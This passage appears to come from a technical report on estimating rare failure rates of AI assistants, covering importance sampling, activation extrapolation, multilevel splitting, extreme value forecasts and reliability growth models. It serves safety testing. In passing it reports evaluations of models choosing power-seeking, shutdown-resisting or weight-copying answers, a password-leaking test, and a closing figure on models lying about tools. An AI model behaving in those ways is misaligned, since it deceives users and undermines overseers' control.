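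The comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. A request that fails once in 10,000 answers produces an average of one failure in the reference sample, and 37% of the time it produces none. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in that sample, so the reference rate for a request they kept would be 58% too high on average if it fails once in 10,000 answers, and at least ten times the true rate if it fails once in 100,000. They acknowledge that the reference is less reliable for very low probabilities. One of their estimates, for a request to Microsoft's Phi-4, is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling.

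A single prompt reveals little about a service, because rewording a request can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. The most dangerous rewording of the Phi-4 request had an estimated failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Ordinary sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers, so the method is useful for finding dangerous prompts even if its smallest estimates are unreliable. Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts, which the next section covers.

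To estimate the failure rate of a whole service, the tester also has to draw prompts from the operational profile. How much testing an altered model saves then depends on where the failures are. System A from the first section fails equally rarely on every prompt, and an altered model could make it fail thousands of times as often. System B fails only on a small group of prompts, where its failure probability is already 10% and an altered model could raise it to 100% at most. That would reduce the testing by at most a factor of ten, because the tester would still have to find those prompts. To find them more often, the tester can draw more prompts from suspect classes and reweight the results, as in the stratified test of dose questions.

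Whole conversations are harder still. If a program plays the user, the probabilities of its messages cancel out of the weights, but the assistant's replies still total about 5,600 tokens in the typical test conversation. Models that reason before answering add thousands more. Angell and colleagues, who tested neither whole conversations nor reasoning models, point out that the weights must include the reasoning even if the grader reads only the answer.

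### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, avoids these weights altogether. A logit is the score from which a model calculates a token's probability. The method blends the logits of the original model with those of a version that seldom refuses:

blended logit = α · original + (1 − α) · altered.

At α = 0 the blend is the altered model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are still fairly common, plots the logarithm of that rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1. For Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the points lay close to a line when the failure rate was below 50%. This pattern has no theoretical explanation, and the method's developers warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

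Small measurement errors grow quickly when such a line is extended. Suppose a tester has only two points, a failure rate of 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6. The line reaches one in a million at α = 1. If the second point came from one failure in 100 samples, a second failure would have raised the measured rate to 2% and the forecast to 32 in a million. The actual method uses more closely spaced points, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

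The developers report that Logit Path Extrapolation needs up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but this figure is for sorting prompts, not measuring rates. They took harmful requests that Qwen never answered in 100 attempts and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. They scored the method by the chance that a request Qwen did answer received a higher estimate than one it never answered. Making every estimate 100 times lower would not change this score. Logit Path Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test, but their version of importance sampling drew every answer from the fully altered model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

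### Failures the altered model doesn't share

An altered model that refuses less often will produce many answers that the deployed model should refuse to give, but it won't necessarily make more of the deployed model's other mistakes. For example, a prompt about a medicine might lead to a severe failure once in a million answers. The deployed model gives help it should have refused in 0.2 answers per million and states a wrong dose in 0.8 per million. The altered model gives the forbidden help in 10% of its answers but still states a wrong dose in only 0.8 per million.

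A test of 1,000 altered samples would then contain about 100 failures, all of the first kind, each with a weight of two in a million. The estimate would be about 0.2 per million, with an apparent 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.24. The true rate is five times the estimate, but the results would contain no sign of the error.

The estimate is still unbiased. About once in 1,250 repetitions, the sample includes a wrong dose. Both models are equally likely to give this answer, so it has a weight of 1 and adds 1,000 per million to the estimate. Averaged over all repetitions, that contributes exactly the missing 0.8 per million. But a tester runs the test only once, and 99.9% of the time the result is far too low. An upper bound at 95% confidence can be too low at most 5% of the time, so an unbiased estimate with a small standard error can be useless as an upper bound.

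Capping the weights makes it possible to bound the failure rate. If the tester draws half the answers from the deployed model and half from the altered one, and weights them all by the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 2. A kind of failure that never appears in k samples could still contribute up to about 6/k to the true rate. Bringing this below one in a million takes 6 million samples. Half of them come from the deployed model, and those 3 million are as many as the plain test uses. Mixing the two models token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, ensures that the altered model can produce any answer the original can, but the cap on the weights grows with every token.

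A tighter bound requires proof that every possible failing answer has a low weight. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* states more generally that, for conventional programs, a better sampling distribution can narrow a bound, but the guarantee must come from a separate calculation that is valid for a finite sample. If the tester stops when the estimate seems to have settled, the calculation must also account for that stopping rule.

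An operator can check for this problem using real failures from user complaints or earlier tests. Both models assign a probability to any text, so the operator can calculate the weight of each failure. If the altered model is no more likely than the deployed one to produce some of these failures, it is poorly suited to measuring that kind of failure. Using several altered models, made in different ways, would cover more kinds. Neither precaution helps with failures that nobody has seen or thought of.

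### Estimates without an example of failure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies whether a rare output's probability can be estimated even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with only one, two or four layers. The models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

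The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. A "failure" meant that the model's next token was a particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

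They tried two approaches:

- Importance sampling over inputs searches for strings that produce the target, using the model's gradients (which show how changing each token would affect the target's score), and reweights what it finds.
- Activation extrapolation never looks for such a string. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target.

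The more successful version of activation extrapolation splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method relies on the two parts being independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. On the same tests without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so it estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate,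 most of all for the rarest targets.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that makes the model fail. Later work at the center uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of inputs and approximate how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next, tracking averages, correlations and some higher-order terms.

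For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But these were simple, untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training gives a language model far more complicated internal structure, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its users' prompts.

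### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting dates from the 1950s, as does importance sampling. It needs a score s that rises as an output gets closer to failure. The tester chooses levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching the last one counts as a failure, and uses the identity

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

At each level, the tester keeps the samples that passed, copies them, and varies the copies until there are enough for the next level. The failure probability is the product of the chances of passing each level, so six levels with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a million. If the samples were independent, 1,000 at each level would give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million samples to match the accuracy of these 6,000. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting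 Algorithm* (2015) describes an unbiased estimator of this kind.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) used splitting to estimate how often random changes to an input would make a neural network fail. Text is harder to vary gradually, because changing one token can change the whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore applies splitting to a model's internal activations. Its score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

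On Wu and Hilton's small transformers, the splitting estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but more scattered. Which method did better overall depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When they were penalized much more than overestimates, activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An operator trying to stay under a safety limit would probably also prefer errors in that direction. The splitting method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and the paper presents it as a way of estimating risk, not certifying safety.

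*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied a related technique from statistical physics to complete texts. The model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read according to a standard formula. The procedure cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule biased towards difficult text. The researchers ran many such steps at several strengths of bias, then combined the results and corrected for the bias.

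The correction depends only on the readability score, not on a ratio for every token, so a text's length alone doesn't make the correction weights uneven. It also doesn't require access to the model's parameters. But each story is a revision of the one before, so the samples are far from independent.

When each method used about 400 million tokens, this technique measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the hardest stories were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which someone looking for difficult prose might not have expected. Dorman and colleagues think their estimates for the rarest stories are probably right to within an order of magnitude. For some of these stories, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by almost its full value.

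These results come from one prompt and stories of 100 tokens. Severe failures also lack a natural score like readability, and a yes-or-no grader doesn't show which of two harmless answers was closer to being dangerous. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a substitute score that varies gradually and correlates well with the real failure, but a failure that the substitute score doesn't signal in advance would be as hard to reach as before.

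### Guaranteed bounds

DiSE, the tool presented in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divides the possible inputs of a conventional program into regions according to the branches in the code. It samples within the regions it can't settle by proof, and widens the margin of error by the probability of any region it has neither settled nor sampled.

In one experiment, the program flagged about 0.67% of inputs, and the task was to decide whether that rate was above or below a threshold. DiSE needed about 520 runs, even with thresholds extremely close to the true rate. With plain sampling, 200,000 runs weren't enough once the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. On 126 public test programs with an assumed distribution of inputs, DiSE found the exact rate for 59. Its guarantee depends on knowing the exact distribution of inputs, and the operator of an assistant doesn't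 know it.

A language model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) explores part of this tree. If the failing answers found have a total probability f and the unexplored branches have a total probability u, the true failure probability lies between f and f + u. This range is certain to contain the true value, unlike a 95% confidence interval, which has a 5% chance of missing it.

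The main example is a small model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. One version got every test question right when it always chose the most probable token, yet it assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that this method never selects. The approach also worked on a model that writes chemical formulas and has a vocabulary about 50 times as large.

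Searching through possible answers can't bound the failure rate of a chat assistant. An assistant with just two plausible tokens at each of 100 positions would have about 10³⁰ possible answers. Even a search that covered 99.99% of the probability at every token would leave about 11% of the total probability unexplored after 1,115 tokens. The method is more practical for very short outputs, such as a model's choice among a few permitted actions.

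*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree in larger models, but only for a lower bound. It uses the model's internal activations to guide the search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Even with poor guidance, the total can't exceed the true failure probability, because missing a harmful answer only lowers the bound. The calculation assumes that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so it doesn't suit an assistant that states a dangerous dose and then corrects itself.

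With a budget of only 1,000 tokens per test, plain sampling found no failures, while the tree search usually found some. The upper bounds still came from plain sampling and were very loose, ranging from 3.8% to 28%. The most informative result was for a harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability of failure was at least 1.3 per million and, at 95% confidence, no more than 10%. In three of the experiments, the grader checked only whether an answer contained any of three listed terms, so it could count an answer as harmful even if the answer had little practical use.

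A lower bound on a model's failure rate can prove that the model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Proving that a whole service is too dangerous is still difficult, because each bound applies to a single prompt. If one conversation in 1,000 began with a prompt whose failure probability was at least 1.3 per million, the bound would prove only that the assistant's overall failure rate is at least 1.3 per billion conversations.

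## Can failures at deployment scale be extrapolated from a small test?

A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss the worst prompt in a day of 10 million conversations, but it may show how the worst prompt's failure rate rises as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure how often the model fails on each test prompt, fit a line to the ten highest results, and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use. Their forecasts can warn of failures that never occurred in the test, but they are not upper bounds, because a small test can't guarantee that the line continues.

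### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate, for example, how high a river will rise once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families:

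- Gumbel, for tails that thin out quickly, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions
- Fréchet, for heavier tails, where extreme values are much more common
- reversed Weibull, for many quantities with an upper limit

A probability has an upper limit of 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each per-prompt failure probability p into a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

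A prompt that fails once in a million answers scores −2.63, one that fails half the time scores 0.37, and one that fails 99% of the time scores 4.6. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The reason to expect a Gumbel distribution here is an analogy with training. When developers train language models, the average of −log p on new text tends to fall as a power of the computation used. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the worst resembles more training, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

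### The forecast

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, and the line gives

−log n = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last step with log n − b, which is a sign error. Converting the correct version back into probabilities gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% of prompts each fail at least once in a million answers and the top 0.1% at least once in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast applies the same one-third reduction for each further tenfold increase in prompts.

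| Number of prompts n | −log p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (observed) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 1.8 | 16% |

The sign as printed would make the forecast for 100,000 prompts 99.6% instead of 1.7%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the correct form in its analysis of the method.

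Even if the line is exactly right, the failure rate of the worst of 100,000 prompts varies from one sample to the next. In the example, it would be between 0.7% and 9% in nine samples out of ten.

### Three kinds of risk

The same line can forecast three quantities, which are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst of 100,000 prompts | 1.7% |
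| Share of prompts that fail more than 10% of the time | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Chance of at least one failure when each of 100,000 prompts gets one answer | 12% |

The first matters most if someone might find the worst prompt and repeat it. The second shows how common reliably bad prompts are. The third depends on the average over all prompts, which is the failure rate in the running example. That average is about 1.3 per million, slightly above the limit, and the worst 0.1% of prompts contribute more than 90% of it. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain about one such prompt, so nearly the whole estimate comes from the extended part of the line.

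### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They drew separate test and deployment sets from these prompts, with 100 to 1,000 in each test set and usually 10,000 to 90,000 in each deployment set. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

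A second set of experiments used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, along with 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants. Choosing the misaligned answer counted as a failure.

The comparison method, a log-normal fit, assumes that all prompt scores are normally distributed, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The table shows average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors.

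| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics: worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous topics: share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous topics: chance of any failure | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

On the dangerous topics, the line's forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If the average error of 47 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to 22 with 1,000.

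The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive because many questions already had a high probability of the misaligned answer in the test, so the maximum could not rise much at deployment. When the test maximum was below 50%, the forecast was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

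The log-normal fit underestimated the worst prompt on dangerous topics 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimating less often is useful in a safety test, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that overestimates can cause false alarms and misdirect auditors.

### The cost of seeing the tail

The main experiments measured the probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence, or a keyword within it, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability may be far below the probability that it gives dangerous help.

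To check whether the method works for a broader kind of failure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest value in the test was used instead. The result is encouraging, but 100 answers are too few to measure a probability far below 1%, so the experiment covered only topics on which failures were fairly common.

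In the worked example, the tenth-worst test prompt fails once in a million answers. To see it fail once, a tester would need about a million answers to each of the 1,000 prompts, or a billion in total. Testing the assistant directly against its limit takes 3 million conversations. The extrapolation therefore saves work only if the tester can measure per-prompt probabilities with far fewer answers, for example by using the importance sampling described earlier, but little evidence supports that method at such low probabilities.

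### Ten points and a straight line

Ten scores are too few to fit a line precisely. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the most efficient estimate of its slope has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, changing the slope by that much while holding the value for the top 0.1% fixed moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 4.4%.

The fitting procedure also tends to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it places the highest test scores slightly too close to the ordinary ones, which makes the forecast rise too quickly. If the tail is exactly straight and deployment involves 100 times as many prompts as the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many prompts as are in deployment. This bias probably explains part of the low rate of underestimates. It is also consistent with a remark by Jones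 and colleagues that their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. Plotting the ten scores at different positions removes the bias but not the random error.

The tail may not be straight. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail curves downward on this scale and looks straight only over a short range. The next table keeps the two observed points from the worked example and changes only the tail beyond them. In the heavier tail, each tenfold increase in prompts raises the score 1.5 times as much as the previous tenfold increase did.

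| Tail beyond the test | Worst of 100,000 prompts | Worst of 10 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.7% | 5% |
| Straight line | 1.7% | 16% |
| Heavier tail | 13% | 94% |

A test of 1,000 prompts could hardly distinguish these three cases. The original experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of use in the running example requires extrapolating by four.

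Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat. They used eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and measured the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, every model's median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. For each model, at the deployment size where its forecast was worst, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend as models got larger.

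That is a harsh test, since the ten highest of 44 scores cover almost a quarter of the prompts and are a poor guide to the tail. But forecasts from larger tests were also wrong. For a closely related score on the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Forecasts of answer length and toxicity were mostly too high, probably because these scores have an upper limit and the line runs past it. An operator therefore can't assume that errors will be on the safe side.

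### A trigger in one prompt in 10 million

A tail can also contain a separate kind of prompt that the test missed. Suppose a certain error code makes the assistant fail every time and appears in one prompt in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of including it. If the sample doesn't include the code, the scores and the forecast are the same as if the code didn't exist. Yet in the running example, the code would cause an average of one severe failure a day.

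In general, if a rare kind of prompt makes up a share ε of use, the probability that m test prompts all miss it and N prompts in use include it is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that it will be absent from 1,000 test prompts but appear in a day of traffic. It would cause 100 severe failures a day, ten times the assistant's limit.

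Direct testing works better in this case. A random sample of 3 million conversations would contain the more common trigger about 30 times, so the assistant would almost certainly fail the test. The sample would probably miss the trigger that occurs once in 10 million, but the zero-failure bound would still be valid because it does not depend on how failures are spread across prompts.

Fitting a better curve wouldn't help if the scores of ordinary prompts contain no information about the trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts from small samples match its worst results on large ones. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the most effective attacks made up only 0.32% of the prompts. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

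The first attempt on real toxic prompts left the models unable to answer ordinary questions. A gentler version avoided this and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Both versions need the rare kind of prompt in the training set, so neither protects against a trigger nobody has found.

### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests, using the failure probabilities they had estimated by importance sampling. They assigned 30% of these prompts at random to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

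1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F directly from the test set, without fitting a tail, and report that the forecasts were reliable at different thresholds.

The random split makes this an easy test. With 25 versions of each request, almost every request has some versions in both sets, so the deployment set contains new wordings but practically no new requests. The deployment set is also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

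Without a fitted tail, the method also can't predict risks above the highest value in the test set, because F is 1 for any higher threshold and the forecast is zero. With a random 30/70 split, however, there is a 70% chance that the worst prompt is in the deployment set. The experiment supports forecasting how often known levels of risk will recur, which is useful, but it doesn't test extrapolation to rarer prompts. The efficient estimates of per-prompt probabilities could still serve as the scores used to fit a line.

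### Does the line describe the model or the prompts?

The slope of the line depends on both the model and how much the prompts vary. Jones and colleagues compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as ways to find failures. In one example, with the same number of prompts from each, Sonnet's worst prompt was more dangerous than Haiku's, and the gap widened as the number of prompts grew. The two sets of prompts therefore gave different lines for the same behaviour.

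Adding harmless prompts lowers the forecast. If nine out of ten prompts in a new collection never fail and the rest come from the worked example, only about 10,000 of 100,000 prompts can fail. The forecast for the worst prompt falls from 1.7% to 0.2%, although the model is the same.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. The researchers generated prompts from random numbers using the vocabulary of a separate language model, so others can reproduce the exact distribution. The results varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution. The researchers recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

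The estimate can depend on the prompts as long as they come from the operational profile. The main experiments on dangerous topics used artificial collections of prompts, so the results are evidence that the extrapolation can work, but they don't estimate how often real users would receive dangerous help. The test and deployment sets also came from the same collection, so the results don't show what happens when use changes, which a later section covers.

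An operator can shorten the extrapolation once the service is running. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest per-prompt failure probability during deployment and updating the forecast as prompts accumulate. If the operator in the running example scored a random million of the first day's 10 million prompts, it would need to extend the line only tenfold to cover a day of similar traffic, instead of 10,000-fold from the original test.

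## Do reliability growth models work for a model that is repeatedly fixed?

Developers keep changing an assistant after its release, often to fix failures that users or testers reported. Each change makes earlier test results less relevant to the current version. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the record of past failures and repairs to predict how often the repaired system will fail. If the operator in the running example could trust such a prediction, it wouldn't have to run 3 million new test conversations after every repair.

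Growth models have predicted the number of remaining faults in some conventional programs quite well. They are much less suited to language models, because an update can make one failure less likely while making another more likely.

### Three classic growth models

Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the standard formulas. The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults and that each fault causes failures at the same rate φ. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and they never add a new one. While they wait for failure number i, failures therefore arrive at the rate

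z = φ · (N − (i − 1)).

With 100 faults and φ = 0.02 a day, failures arrive at 2 a day at first, and each repair lowers this by 0.02.

The Goel-Okumoto model, from 1979, is a continuous version of the same idea. If a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which testing detects each one, the expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a · (1 − e^(−bt)),

and failures arrive at the rate a · b · e^(−bt). With a = 100 and b = 0.02 a day, testers should have found about 86 faults after 100 days. About 14 remain, and failures arrive at 0.27 a day.

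Real faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, as Adams found at IBM. Testers tend to find the frequent ones first, so later repairs help less. The Musa-Okumoto model, from 1984, allows for this by assuming that each repair lowers the arrival rate by about the same proportion θ, with no limit on the total number of failures. If λ₀ is the arrival rate at the start, then

m(t) = (1/θ) · ln(λ₀ · θ · t + 1),

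and failures arrive at the rate λ₀/(λ₀ · θ · t + 1). The table compares this model with Goel-Okumoto. Both start at 2 failures a day and reach about 86 failures by day 100, which makes θ about 1.7%.

| | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures by day 50 | 63 | 58 |
| Expected failures by day 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Failures per day on day 100 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Failures per day after a year | 0.0014 | 0.15 |
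| Time until failures arrive once in 100 days | 265 days | 16 years |

An analyst could hardly tell from the first 100 days of failure data which model is right. On day 50 their predictions differ by 5 failures, while such a count has a standard deviation of about 8 from chance alone. But after a year the predictions differ by a factor of about 100.

Suppose each day of testing covers a million random conversations with the assistant. After 100 days, Goel-Okumoto estimates the failure rate at 0.27 per million, well within the limit of one per million. But three more days of testing without a failure would show that the final version meets the limit, with no assumptions about the repairs. An assistant that fails 0.27 times per million conversations would have a 44% chance of passing this test. The growth model therefore saves little testing, and the operator has to rely on its assumptions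 about how repairs reduce the failure rate.

### The record on conventional software

Some of the best published results come from Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed continuous service. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted nine growth models to the defects that testers found in four Tandem software releases. The Goel-Okumoto model gave the most stable and accurate predictions.

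| Release | Defects found in the year after release | Defects that the model predicted would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 28 | 33 |

Three of the four predictions are very close. The exception is Release 2, a preliminary version that few customers used, so the 8 defects found may reflect how little it was used more than how many defects it contained. Wood got a better result by treating Releases 2 and 3 as one program that gained new code partway through testing.

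The accuracy in this table partly reflects choices that Wood made for each release. He combined two releases and added test hours from other groups for Release 4. Wood says the need for both changes was clear during testing, but he also says he examined Release 2 more closely because its estimate was too high. The accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of growth model. At the end of testing for Release 1, Goel-Okumoto predicted 133 defects in total, and the actual number was 134. Six of the alternative models gave predictions ranging from 102 to 462.

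The predictions also depended on how Wood measured the amount of testing. Hours of computer time worked well, but calendar time and the number of test cases did not. For Release 4, the calendar-time prediction fell from 457 defects to 85 in four weeks, while the prediction based on computer time stayed near 50. Even with computer time, predictions stabilized only after about 60% of the test period.

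Wood predicted the number of remaining defects but not how often customers would see a failure, because it is hard to convert hours of testing into hours of use. An operator with a limit on its failure rate needs to know how often failures will happen, which the number of defects alone doesn't determine, since ten defects might cause one failure a year or one every hour.

The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of defence systems, is much less favourable to growth models. It concludes that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects. The Council prefers predictions based on properties of the code, such as how many lines programmers recently changed. These properties have no obvious counterpart in a language model's weights.

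### Why growth models still need long tests

Butler and Finelli asked whether growth models could remove the need for the million years of testing that their flight software would require. They used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% at the first bug to 0.08% at the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values implied that each repair cut the failure probability by a factor of about four.

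The requirement was at most 2.8 failures per 10^15 inputs. If the line continued, the program would meet it after 23 repairs. But programmers can repair bug 23 only after it causes a failure. At its predicted rate, this would take an average of 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

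A system that receives one input a minute has an easier requirement per input. Even if testers could run it 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years.

The objection is weaker at one failure per million. The same line would reach that level after nine repairs, and the ninth bug would appear after an average of about 270,000 tests. Finding all nine would take about 350,000 tests, far fewer than the 3 million needed to test the final version directly. However, this reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the last repair made failures four times rarer. The line was already about three times too low at the sixth bug, where it gives 0.026% but the measured value was 0.077%.

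### What counts as a repair to a language model?

Growth models that count faults need a way to tell whether two failures have the same cause. At Tandem, 30% to 40% of the problem reports filed during testing were repeats or not defects, and developers sorted them by analysing each report. Developers of a language model can't trace a failure to a line of code. If an assistant recommends dangerous doses of two different medicines, it could have one fault or two, so the total number of faults has no clear value.

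Programmers can also remove a fault from ordinary code completely, whereas retraining a language model usually only makes a failure less likely. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of a certain failure from one in 1,000 answers to one in 100,000. A growth model that counts faults would treat the fault as removed, although the failure will occur again. Checking the patch is also hard, because showing with 95% confidence that the probability is now at most one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without a failure.

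Retraining can also affect behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the patch makes the assistant's advice on combining medicines much safer but also makes the assistant too reassuring about symptoms.

| Kind of failure | Share of conversations | Failure rate within these, before | After | Failures per million conversations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
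| Dangerous advice on combining medicines | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| False reassurance about symptoms | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Both | | | | 1.20 | 2.01 |

The repair worked as intended, but the assistant now has about 20 severe failures a day instead of 12. The Jelinski-Moranda model would predict fewer failures than before, because the developer has fixed one more fault. Retesting only the questions about medicines would also wrongly suggest that failures had fallen.

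Some failures often become more common from one model version to the next while others become less common. In OpenAI's measurements of real use, lying about tools became three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while requests for needless confirmation fell by more than half.

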